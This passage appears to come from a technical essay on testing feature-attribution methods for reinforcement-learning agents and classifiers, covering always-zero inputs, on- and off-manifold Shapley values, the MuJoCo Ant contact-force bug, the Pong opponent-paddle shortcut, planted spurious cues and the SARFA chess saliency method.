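| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Masking one input to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, data averages as baseline | 0 | 0.75 |
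| Marginal (interventional) Shapley values | 0 | 0.75 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0 | 0.75 if $h$ is independent of the other inputs |

Adding noise gives the velocity feature a nonzero score because it creates velocities that never occur. Both kinds of Shapley value avoid this by drawing replacement values from the data, where velocity is always zero.

Masking to zero has the opposite weakness when a feature is rarely or never zero. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two classes of points that a network can tell apart by their $x$-coordinate. The data determine the boundary between the classes only where there are points, and elsewhere it may depend on the network's random starting weights. Setting every $y$-coordinate to zero moves one class across an arbitrary part of the boundary, and accuracy drops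 from 100 to 50 per cent, so a reader would conclude that $y$ was the key feature.

### Directions in which the data never vary

An always-zero feature is the simplest case of a more general problem. Data determine a network's outputs at the inputs that occur and its slope in the directions in which those inputs vary, but not its slope in other directions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* using the data manifold, the region where real data lie, which is usually much smaller than the whole input space.

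Suppose every real input to a linear policy satisfies an equation $\hat{w}^{\top}x = b$. Then $\hat{w}^{\top}x - b$ is zero on all real data, so adding any multiple $\lambda$ of it to the logit changes no output there. But it changes the gradient from $w$ to $w + \lambda\hat{w}$. In the worked example the equation is $v=0$, so the velocity's weight could be 0.09 or 900 instead of 0.9 without affecting any action.

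Anders and colleagues show how someone could exploit this freedom. In their example, a bank decides on loans using a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, with the two features scaled to similar sizes. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, as a third input. It can now add $1000(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the formula without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the bank appears, from the explanation, to consider mainly money.

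The same freedom exists in neural networks. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on the data and almost any chosen gradient explanation. If the data vary in $d$ directions out of $D$ and the scores are suitably scaled, the average squared difference from the chosen explanation is at most $d/D$. On three image datasets, they trained networks whose heatmaps showed the number 42 for every picture. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

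Those networks were manipulated on purpose, but ordinary training also leaves the gradients in those directions unconstrained. Anders and colleagues describe them as "essentially chosen at random". High scores on irrelevant inputs can also have causes other than leftover weights. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), several attribution methods gave high scores to irrelevant parts of images, and the random starting weights contributed little to this. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs did not have this problem.

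### Should explanations use only realistic inputs?

If the trouble comes from inputs that never occur, an obvious answer is to keep explanations away from them. Researchers disagree about this, mainly over whether to use interventional Shapley values, also called marginal or off-manifold, or conditional ones, also called on-manifold. In symbols, the two ways of filling in absent features are:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

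Here $x_S$ stands for the present features and $\bar S$ for the absent ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

Features that are always zero score zero under both versions, so the dispute depends instead on features that vary together. Suppose the game displays an icon whenever the agent has the key, and the policy receives the icon as a fourth input $c$. Since $c$ always equals $h$, ordinary gradient descent gives both weights the same update at every step. The data determine the sum of the weights, −1.5, and the random starting values determine the difference between them. The table shows three policies that could result, all of which act identically in every state that occurs.

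| Weight on $h$ | Weight on $c$ | Marginal scores ($h$, $c$) | Conditional scores ($h$, $c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 0.4 | 0.95, −0.2 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.1, 0.65 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.75, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The first two rows illustrate the case for conditional values, since the marginal scores there depend on the random starting weights. The third row shows the known drawback of conditional values, which is that they give $c$ credit even though the policy does not use it.

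Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional values in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They generated data points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, and made 1 per cent of the points outliers by having the first five features follow the opposite value. A model detected the outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong when there was more. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate. The marginal calculation mixes features from different data points, which creates combinations that look like outliers.

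The reference set of five features is based on how Frye and colleagues made the outliers, so it describes what the task requires. The model has perfect accuracy, so it probably relied on the same features. The evidence that mixing creates outliers is stronger because it comes from the model's outputs.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument concerns hidden bias. They trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. The adjustment reduced the marginal score for sex to zero but left the conditional score similar. They consider the conditional result correct because other inputs can reveal a person's sex. They acknowledge that conditional values measure dependence on the information in a feature rather than on the feature itself.

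Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object to exactly this, for the reason that the third row of the table illustrates. They accept that marginal values depend too much on how a model behaves outside the data. Their compromise, ManifoldShap, sets the present features by intervention and then keeps only the resulting inputs that fall in a chosen region $Z$:

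$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

The expression $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features to those values instead of selecting cases that already have them. In the example with the icon, ManifoldShap still can't identify the input that the policy uses if $Z$ contains only states that occur, because $h$ and $c$ are equal in all of them. It would again give $h$ and $c$ a score of 0.375 each. No method that evaluates only realistic inputs can identify the input either, since the three policies are indistinguishable on those inputs. A wider $Z$ could separate the policies, but the starting weights would again have some influence.

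*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds practical objections to conditional values. Sampling realistic replacements can take 10 to 100 times as much computation. Using only matching records from the dataset takes less, but if every feature value in a state is unique, the state matches only itself and all features get the same score. Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues reply that the scores then explain the product instead of the model. In their example, the model depends only on $x_1$, but the density cancels that dependence exactly, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero.

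When testing whether determining concepts score high in the icon example, it is most useful to treat $h$ and $c$ as one concept. Their scores add up to 0.75 in every row of the table, under both versions. The data support the claim that having the key matters, but we can't tell from them which of the two inputs the policy uses. Someone who needs to know, for instance because the icon might be missing in a later version of the game, has to test the policy on a state that did not occur in training.

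### The simulated ant

Researchers have accidentally trained policies with many inputs that were always zero. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, is a standard test for reinforcement learning. In versions 2 and 3, its policy receives 111 numbers. The first 27 are positions and velocities, and the other 84 are contact forces, six for each of 14 parts. The GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* points out that all 84 forces were zero, although the ant was touching the ground. Users traced the fault to version 2.0 of the physics simulator, MuJoCo, and also found it in the Humanoid robot. One user asked whether published results from these environments could be trusted. Another replied that comparisons under the same simulator version should remain valid, but comparisons across versions were pointless.

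The fault was still there years later. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) ran ten million steps of random actions, and every contact force was zero throughout. After switching to MuJoCo 1.5, JamesKCS recorded the lowest and highest value of every input over a million steps. Of the 84 forces, 54 now varied between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1, and the other 30 were still always zero.

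Those 30 inputs belong to five parts. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation, one part is the "worldbody", the fixed background of the simulation, whose forces are zero by definition. Version 5 removes the worldbody's six inputs because they "provided no useful information to the agent". The other four parts are leg segments. They might register forces under a trained policy that moves differently, so random play does not show that their inputs are useless.

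Always-zero inputs can also be deliberate. In a GitHub discussion about recreating these robots in another simulator, a developer says they filled in missing observations with zeros to keep the observation vector at its original length.

None of these pages discusses explanations, but the derivation above applies to them. In a policy trained on the faulty versions without weight decay, 84 of the 111 inputs, or 76 per cent, keep their initial first-layer weights. If training had made the other weights no larger on average, about three quarters of the highest plain gradients would belong to forces that were always zero during training. Training usually enlarges useful weights, so the real share may be lower and would need to be measured.

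### Would the policy react if the input moved?

The plain gradient's score for an always-zero feature correctly describes the function that the network computes. In the worked example, the gradient for the key's velocity is 0.9. If the velocity changed to −1, the logit would fall to −0.1 and the agent would stop going right. But the score doesn't explain any action the agent has taken, because the velocity contributed nothing to those actions.

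The reply matters when the input might stop being zero. If an Ant policy is trained on the faulty simulator and then run on MuJoCo 1.5, 54 inputs that were always zero start to vary. Suppose that the starting weights are uniform between $-1/\sqrt{111}$ and $1/\sqrt{111}$, a common default, and that all 54 forces are at a limit of −1 or 1. The forces then add a random amount, typically about 0.4 in size, to the input of each first-layer unit. Whether that makes the robot stumble depends on the rest of the network, but the policy was not trained to handle it. Repairing a sensor that was disconnected during training would have a similar effect, as would a loose wire that picks up noise.

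Inputs that were informative in training can also become constant later. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a physical version of the robot with 24 observations and notes that the simulator's external forces are difficult to obtain on hardware. If engineers moved a simulated policy to such a robot and filled the missing force inputs with zeros, the weights on those inputs would already be trained, so the policy would respond to each zero as if the robot's parts were touching nothing.

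An engineer looking for such risks therefore needs different scores from someone asking why the agent went right. The gradient is only a starting point for the engineer because it doesn't measure how far the input might move. For a linear policy, multiplying the gradient by a plausible range of faulty values gives a rough estimate of their effect. For a neural network, it is safer to feed in the faulty values and observe the actions.

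### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to record the range of every input, as JamesKCS did, and list the inputs that never change. The record must be long enough to include rare events. If an emergency signal comes on once in 100,000 steps on average, a record of 10,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, which would make the signal appear to be always zero.

Once an input is known to be always zero, setting its first-layer weights to zero removes the leftover score without retraining. In the worked example, the logit becomes $0.8k - 1.5h$, which gives the same action in every state that occurs. The policy will then ignore the input if it ever becomes nonzero. This is probably better than reacting randomly, but the policy could miss a warning that someone later wants it to use. If the constant is not zero, the input's contribution must first be added to the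 bias.

Removing the input before training is cleaner and can save time. The Farama Foundation's announcement, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, reports that training is 5 to 7 per cent faster for Ant and two humanoid robots. However, older policies no longer work because they expect more inputs. Weight decay works without a list of constant inputs, but it also shrinks useful weights.

Changing the attribution method does not change the policy. Multiplying each attribution by its input value takes little extra compute and gives always-zero features a score of zero, but it also hides zeros that are informative. It can also make an explanation look better than it is, because the input's own pattern appears in the result. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird no matter which layer of the classifier had random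 weights. Baselines drawn from the data keep informative zeros visible, but the scores then depend on which states the data contains.

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data do not vary. In the worked example, this leaves 0.8 for $k$, 1.5 for $h$ and 0 for $v$, which passes the test. The calculation is easy there because the direction to remove is a single input. For images, one has to estimate the directions from neighbouring data points or with an extra neural network. The estimation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

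Qin and colleagues instead train additional networks to reconstruct a realistic input from the features that the explanation keeps, which they then pass to the original classifier. This avoids the arbitrary parts of the boundary, but the result then depends on how well the reconstruction works. Logical methods can exclude impossible inputs outright if someone can specify which inputs are impossible.

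## Agents that rely on a planted or unintended cue

A shortcut, unlike an always-zero input, influences the policy's actions, although nobody meant it to. If researchers plant a shortcut, or remove a cue and see the policy fail, they know at least one concept that belongs in the reference set without assuming that the network plays the way a person would.

### Hint pixels in Atari frames

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents to copy a strong expert agent in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They planted "hint pixels" at the top of every frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents had the same training but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart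 by watching them play.

In all three games, the saliency maps distinguished the agents that relied on the planted hint from the control agents. The researchers made these maps by perturbation, blurring one small patch of the frame at a time. The control agents make this result more convincing because a method that only highlighted bright or isolated pixels would also have highlighted the random hints those agents saw.

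The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 35.5 per cent chose the control agent and 48.4 per cent chose the one that used the hints. With the maps, 58.1 per cent chose the control agent and 25.8 per cent chose the other. Most students then named the hints as the second agent's main source of information, but some still named the ball, because the map marked both in some frames.

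Those frames point to a gap in the design. A correct hint makes the rest of the screen unnecessary, but a network could still use it, since the control agents had learned from the screen alone. Greydanus and colleagues do not report removing the hints. Changing a hint to indicate a different action, and counting how often the agent took that action, would have been even more informative.

A planted cue like this is also easier to find than a natural one. The hints sit in a strip where nothing else matters, so any saliency there is suspicious, whereas a natural cue may be an ordinary game object that viewers expect the agent to watch. The hints are also so small that the blur, which has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, almost erases them. It would leave an isolated pixel with about 2 per cent of its brightness, while a blurred paddle's position is still roughly visible. The researchers also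 had a control agent for comparison and knew what they were looking for.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong contains an unintended cue. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the Atari program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

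Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distances between them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one Pong agent, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal than the ball, which sometimes flickers. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent might use its paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position.

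Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. SCoBots and ordinary neural agents had averaged about 16 or 17 points in normal Pong, where the maximum is 21. Both fell to about −21, the level of random play. Yet saliency maps for the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play.

An invisible opponent is off-distribution, so the agents might have failed because the screen looked strange. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, tried a gentler change, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. These are the average scores, where PPO is a standard training algorithm:

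| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on normal Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained on the changed game | not reported | 18.1 |
| Human players | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The changed game is no harder, since an agent trained on it does very well and people score about the same in both versions (the human averages may come from as few as three players). The combination of a still paddle and a moving ball is new to the agent, but each position is familiar on its own. Further evidence comes from SCoBots trained without the opponent in their inputs, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

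These results establish that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle. They do not establish that the agents ignored the ball, as descriptions of this shortcut often imply. Suppose an agent aims the centre of its own paddle at a mixture of the two heights:

$$\text{target} = w \cdot y_{\text{opponent}} + (1-w)\cdot y_{\text{ball}}$$

In normal play the two heights are nearly equal, so any value of $w$ works. If the opponent stops 60 pixels from the height at which the ball arrives, the agent's aim is off by $60w$ pixels. Its paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre, so it misses if $w$ is greater than about 0.13. Even an agent that gave the ball 85 per cent of the weight would miss. Measuring $w$ would require moving the ball and the opponent separately and recording which way the agent goes.

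### How a faithful explanation fails the test

In the simplest case, $w=1$, the agent moves up if the opponent's paddle is higher than its own. With the opponent at height 120, the ball at 118 and the agent at 100, the agent moves up. Lowering the opponent to 80 would make the agent move down, while moving the ball would change nothing. Both paddles are necessary and the ball is irrelevant. The table compares the plain gradient's scores with two reference sets, one based on the task of returning the ball and the other on what this policy uses.

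| Object | Size of gradient | Should it score high, given the task? | Should it score high, given the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle | 1 | No | Yes |
| Agent's own paddle | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ball | 0 | Yes | No |

The gradient is right about all three objects, but someone who took the reference set from the task would mark it wrong on two of them. They would accept an explanation that highlighted the ball and the agent's own paddle, even though it would hide the shortcut. The earlier example of the key and the torch has the same problem, but here researchers have shown that trained agents do depend on the wrong object. SCoBots that had no information about the opponent still averaged 17.5 points, which weakens the case for including the opponent's position in the task's reference set on the grounds that a good player aims away from the opponent.

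Delfosse and colleagues argue that the neural agents' maps cast doubt on the faithfulness of such explanations, but their evidence supports a narrower criticism, that a score shows that an object matters but not what the network uses it for. The maps marked the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. If $w$ was between 0 and 1, marking all three objects was correct. The maps misled viewers because they didn't show how the agents used the paddle, and nobody suspected that the agents were using the paddle in place of the ball.

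A low score can also mislead, as a different Pong agent shows. When the ball was approaching, the blur-based maps that Greydanus and colleagues made for their strongest Pong agent showed little besides the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine for beating this particular opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory could still have retained the ball's path from earlier frames. The action may therefore depend on the ball even if it doesn't depend on the ball's image in any single frame.

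### Simplified games as a test for shortcuts

By 2025 the HackAtari collection had grown from 50 altered versions of 16 games to more than 224 versions of over 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to look for shortcuts in general, without relying on explanations. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so an agent could fail just because the new version was difficult. Blüml and colleagues mostly made games easier, and checked that they were easier for people in an online study with more than 120 participants. Human scores rose in 13 of 15 games. The neural agents got worse in most of them, and even IMPALA, the most robust type tested, lost more than half its performance in 10.

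Blüml and colleagues take this as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts, but in some games there is another explanation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and collect points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, the PPO agent in *HackAtari* dropped from 1,838 points to 0. An agent trained on the altered game from the start also scored 0. These agents had probably never learned to climb, so they had no way to score without the monkeys. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, provides better evidence. Giving all the cars the same colour lowered the PPO agent's score from 31.4 to 24.6, although a car's colour doesn't affect whether it is safe to cross.

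A total score does not show which actions a cue affected. A reference set for a single move would require changing the car colours in that state and checking whether the move changes.

### Forcing a network to use a known feature

Researchers working with image classifiers have a stricter way to plant a cue. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) started from the objection that a network can ignore a planted cue if the rest of the input also gives the answer, which applies to the hint pixels too. They retested a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its creators had argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background, but a network trained on it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both. They object similarly to the benchmark in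 Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which also assumes that a network will use an object because it matches the label.

Their solution is to spoil the other evidence. They keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then add a cue, such as a watermark, that matches the new label. A network that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most

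$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$ this limit is 50 per cent, because the original picture carries no information about the label. A network could beat the limit by luck, but with 200 test images the chance of reaching 95 per cent is less than 1 in $10^{40}$, so accuracy that high shows that the network uses the cue.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. For these, they measured what share of the total attribution fell inside the altered region $F$:

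$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69 per cent. But the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40 per cent. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the cue, most methods did not reliably give it a larger share.

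The maps were also better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered. If only one class has watermarks, a network can correctly choose the other class because a corner of the picture has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues count that corner, an informative zero, as part of the correct explanation.

They found even worse results for attention weights, which some researchers use to explain networks that read text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, and because the labels were random, it could only have reached this accuracy by using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

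The same method would be hard to use on a game-playing agent. Scrambling the expert's actions would force the agent to rely on the hints, but the hints would then indicate random moves and the agent would play badly. It is more practical to leave a policy's training as it is, then change the cue and observe the policy's actions.

### Networks built by hand

Even a network that must use a planted region may use only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge shapes. When shown only the central shapes, its accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so a reference set that listed both shapes would have been wrong. Two images is an extreme case, and the test by Zhou and colleagues largely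 avoids the problem because it requires only that the scores fall somewhere inside the region.

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they would know how much each pixel mattered. The network counts the pixels of each colour in an image, ignoring the background, and reports the most common colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally. The researchers compared each explanation method's scores with this set of pixels and failed any method that scored below 0.5 on $F_1$, which combines precision and recall.

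Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with a baseline that matched the dark grey background. Background pixels can receive credit when the baseline is black, but they score exactly zero when it is the same grey. Blocking out patches of the image gave the same pattern. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their sign wrong, so it confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.

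Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check a popular way of testing explanations, which is to add or remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the output changes. They ranked the attribution methods using three such tests and correlated each ranking with the true one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. When the researchers rewired the network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. Off-distribution inputs can therefore make the test of an explanation unreliable, as well as the explanation itself.

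Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to trained networks. Their colour detectors are unusually abrupt. A detector for a red value of 127 responds fully at 127 and not at all at 126 or 128, which is difficult for any method that relies on slopes. A method could therefore fail here and still do better on an ordinary network. But a failure does disprove the claim that the method works on every network, and it can reveal a specific fault, such as a bad baseline, to look for in trained networks. A pass is weaker evidence, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as proof that a method is faithful in general.

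### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue to one class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

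They did not assume that the networks had learned the cue. They measured it with a "spurious score", where $c$ is the cue, $j$ the class it was paired with and $f(x)$ the network's answer:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the chance that adding the cue switches the network's answer to class $j$. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and those that scored below 0.1 for every cue counted as normal. A high score shows that the network uses the planted cue, not just that the cue is available, though the network may use other features too.

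Adebayo and colleagues then gave both kinds of network images with the tag. They compared the resulting saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The results for the plain gradient were:

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
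| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when it did not matter as when it did. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps matched the ideal slightly better than those of the network that relied on the tag. The gradient therefore scores determining concepts high, as the test requires, but fails to score irrelevant ones low. Testing only networks that relied on the tag would not reveal this failure. None of the four attribution methods the researchers tried could reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

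A user has even less evidence when the images contain no tag. On such images, the two kinds of network produced different maps under three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user inspecting a single network has no normal network to compare it with, whereas Greydanus and colleagues had their control agents.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw explanations but were not warned about possible cues. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who were warned, the median was still 3 for those with saliency maps. It fell to 2 only for those who used TCAV, a method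 that measures how much a network's answers depend on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a measure for comparing very different kinds of explanation on that task. An explanation could contain enough information to separate the two kinds of network even if the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study could not use it.

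## Chess moves checked against pieces marked by experts

In a chess puzzle, strong players can usually point to the pieces that make the winning move work. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) used such judgements to test SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which scores each piece for its part in a chess engine's move. The paper's main engine, Stockfish 10, searches possible continuations and rates the resulting positions with heuristics rather than a neural network. SARFA also works on neural engines, because it needs only the value an engine gives to each move, but the paper offers only example maps of these scores for them.

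### How SARFA scores a piece

SARFA removes one piece at a time and uses the engine to recompute the value of each move. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of move $a$ in position $s$, let $\hat{a}$ be the move the engine chose, and let $s'$ be the position without the piece. An older method, by Iyer and colleagues, scores the piece by how far the chosen move's value falls, $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$. The blur-based method that Greydanus and colleagues used on Atari agents compares either the probabilities of all the moves or the overall value of the position, before and after the change.

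Puri and colleagues use a position in which White plays Bb6, moving a bishop to b6 to trap Black's rook and queen, to show what can go wrong. A white knight protects the bishop there, so the knight should score high. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it because losing it lowers the value of every move. Removing a black pawn on c6, which also has no part in the trap, changes the move probabilities because it makes a different bishop move, Bb4, more valuable.

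SARFA has one criterion for each of these errors. Specificity requires that removing the piece hurts the chosen move more than the others. To measure this, SARFA turns the values into shares that add up to 1 and takes the fall in the chosen move's share:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Relevance requires that the removal leaves the other moves' standing among themselves alone. SARFA calculates their shares without the chosen move, and compares the shares before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

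$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_{a\neq\hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only three moves are available. Bb6 is worth 3, and Bb4 and the third move are worth 1 each. Removing the white queen lowers the value of all three moves by 9, removing the knight lowers Bb6 to 0, and removing the black pawn raises Bb4 to 4.

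| Piece removed | Fall in the value of Bb6 | Change in move probabilities | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Black pawn | 0 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Iyer's score, in the second column, ranks the queen first, and the score based on move probabilities ranks the pawn first. Only SARFA ranks the knight first. But its score for the pawn is still far from low, because $K$ can't go below 0.59 when there are two other moves that start out equally likely. With thirty such moves, it could fall to 0.23.

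It is also doubtful that the pawn should score low. Puri and colleagues report that removing the pawn makes Bb4 more valuable, but not whether Bb4 overtakes Bb6. If it does, the pawn is necessary for the choice of Bb6, because it explains why the engine didn't prefer Bb4, even though the knight explains why Bb6 works. The test under examination would then require a high score for the pawn, and the relevance criterion would penalise a piece that determined the action.

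### The experts' marks and the puzzle study

Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles with one correct move each. Three players rated above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces that were important for playing that move, and a majority vote decided the final list. The researchers then drew ROC curves, which show how many marked pieces a method finds, and how many unmarked ones it wrongly includes, as the threshold for a "high" score is lowered. The area under SARFA's curve was 0.92, so a marked piece scored higher than an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. SARFA did better than both older methods. The harmonic mean also did better than other ways of combining the two parts of SARFA's score, but that comparison used the same 100 puzzles.

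A separate study tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried fifteen puzzles, each shown without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

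The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer's method as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players who saw those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. The introduction also credits SARFA with gains over existing approaches of nearly 25 per cent in accuracy and 31 per cent in time, but neither figure follows from the table.

If the 600 answers were split evenly, SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no map is about three standard errors. That is unlikely to be chance, even though answers from the same player are not independent. But the players saw a map of the correct move before they had found the move, so the map was a hint. A map that marked only the bishop and its destination would probably have helped more, even though it would not explain why the engine chose the move. The study is good evidence that SARFA's maps are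 useful to puzzle solvers, but not that they are faithful to the engine.

### Do the experts' marks describe the engine?

Puri and colleagues wanted to find which features are important "for the agent", but their experts marked the pieces that make the move good. The project's page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes the marks as what experts "actually pay attention to". If an explanation matches the marks, the match is evidence of plausibility, in the sense used earlier, but showing faithfulness requires a further argument.

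There is reason to expect a strong chess engine's moves to depend on the pieces an expert would mark, because both have to respect the same tactical facts. Suppose the best move is Bb6 and a knight protects that square. Without the knight's protection, the move would lose a bishop, so a strong engine would not play it. Whether a piece is necessary depends only on which move the engine plays in each position, so the engine can depend on the knight even if it calculates nothing like a human. If the engine also plays correctly after a piece is removed, the necessary pieces are exactly those whose removal changes the best move, and an expert can work them out from the board. Expert markings are therefore a much better guide in chess than in Pong, where an agent could win by following the wrong object.

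The argument supports a list of the pieces whose removal changes the engine's move, but the experts marked the pieces involved in the tactic. They would probably leave out the pawn on c6 even if removing it changed the engine's move. They might also mark a piece whose removal weakens the winning move but leaves it the best one available. Puri and colleagues could have listed the removals that changed the top-ranked move and compared that list with the experts' marks. This would have taken almost no extra computation, because SARFA already has the engine value the moves after every removal.

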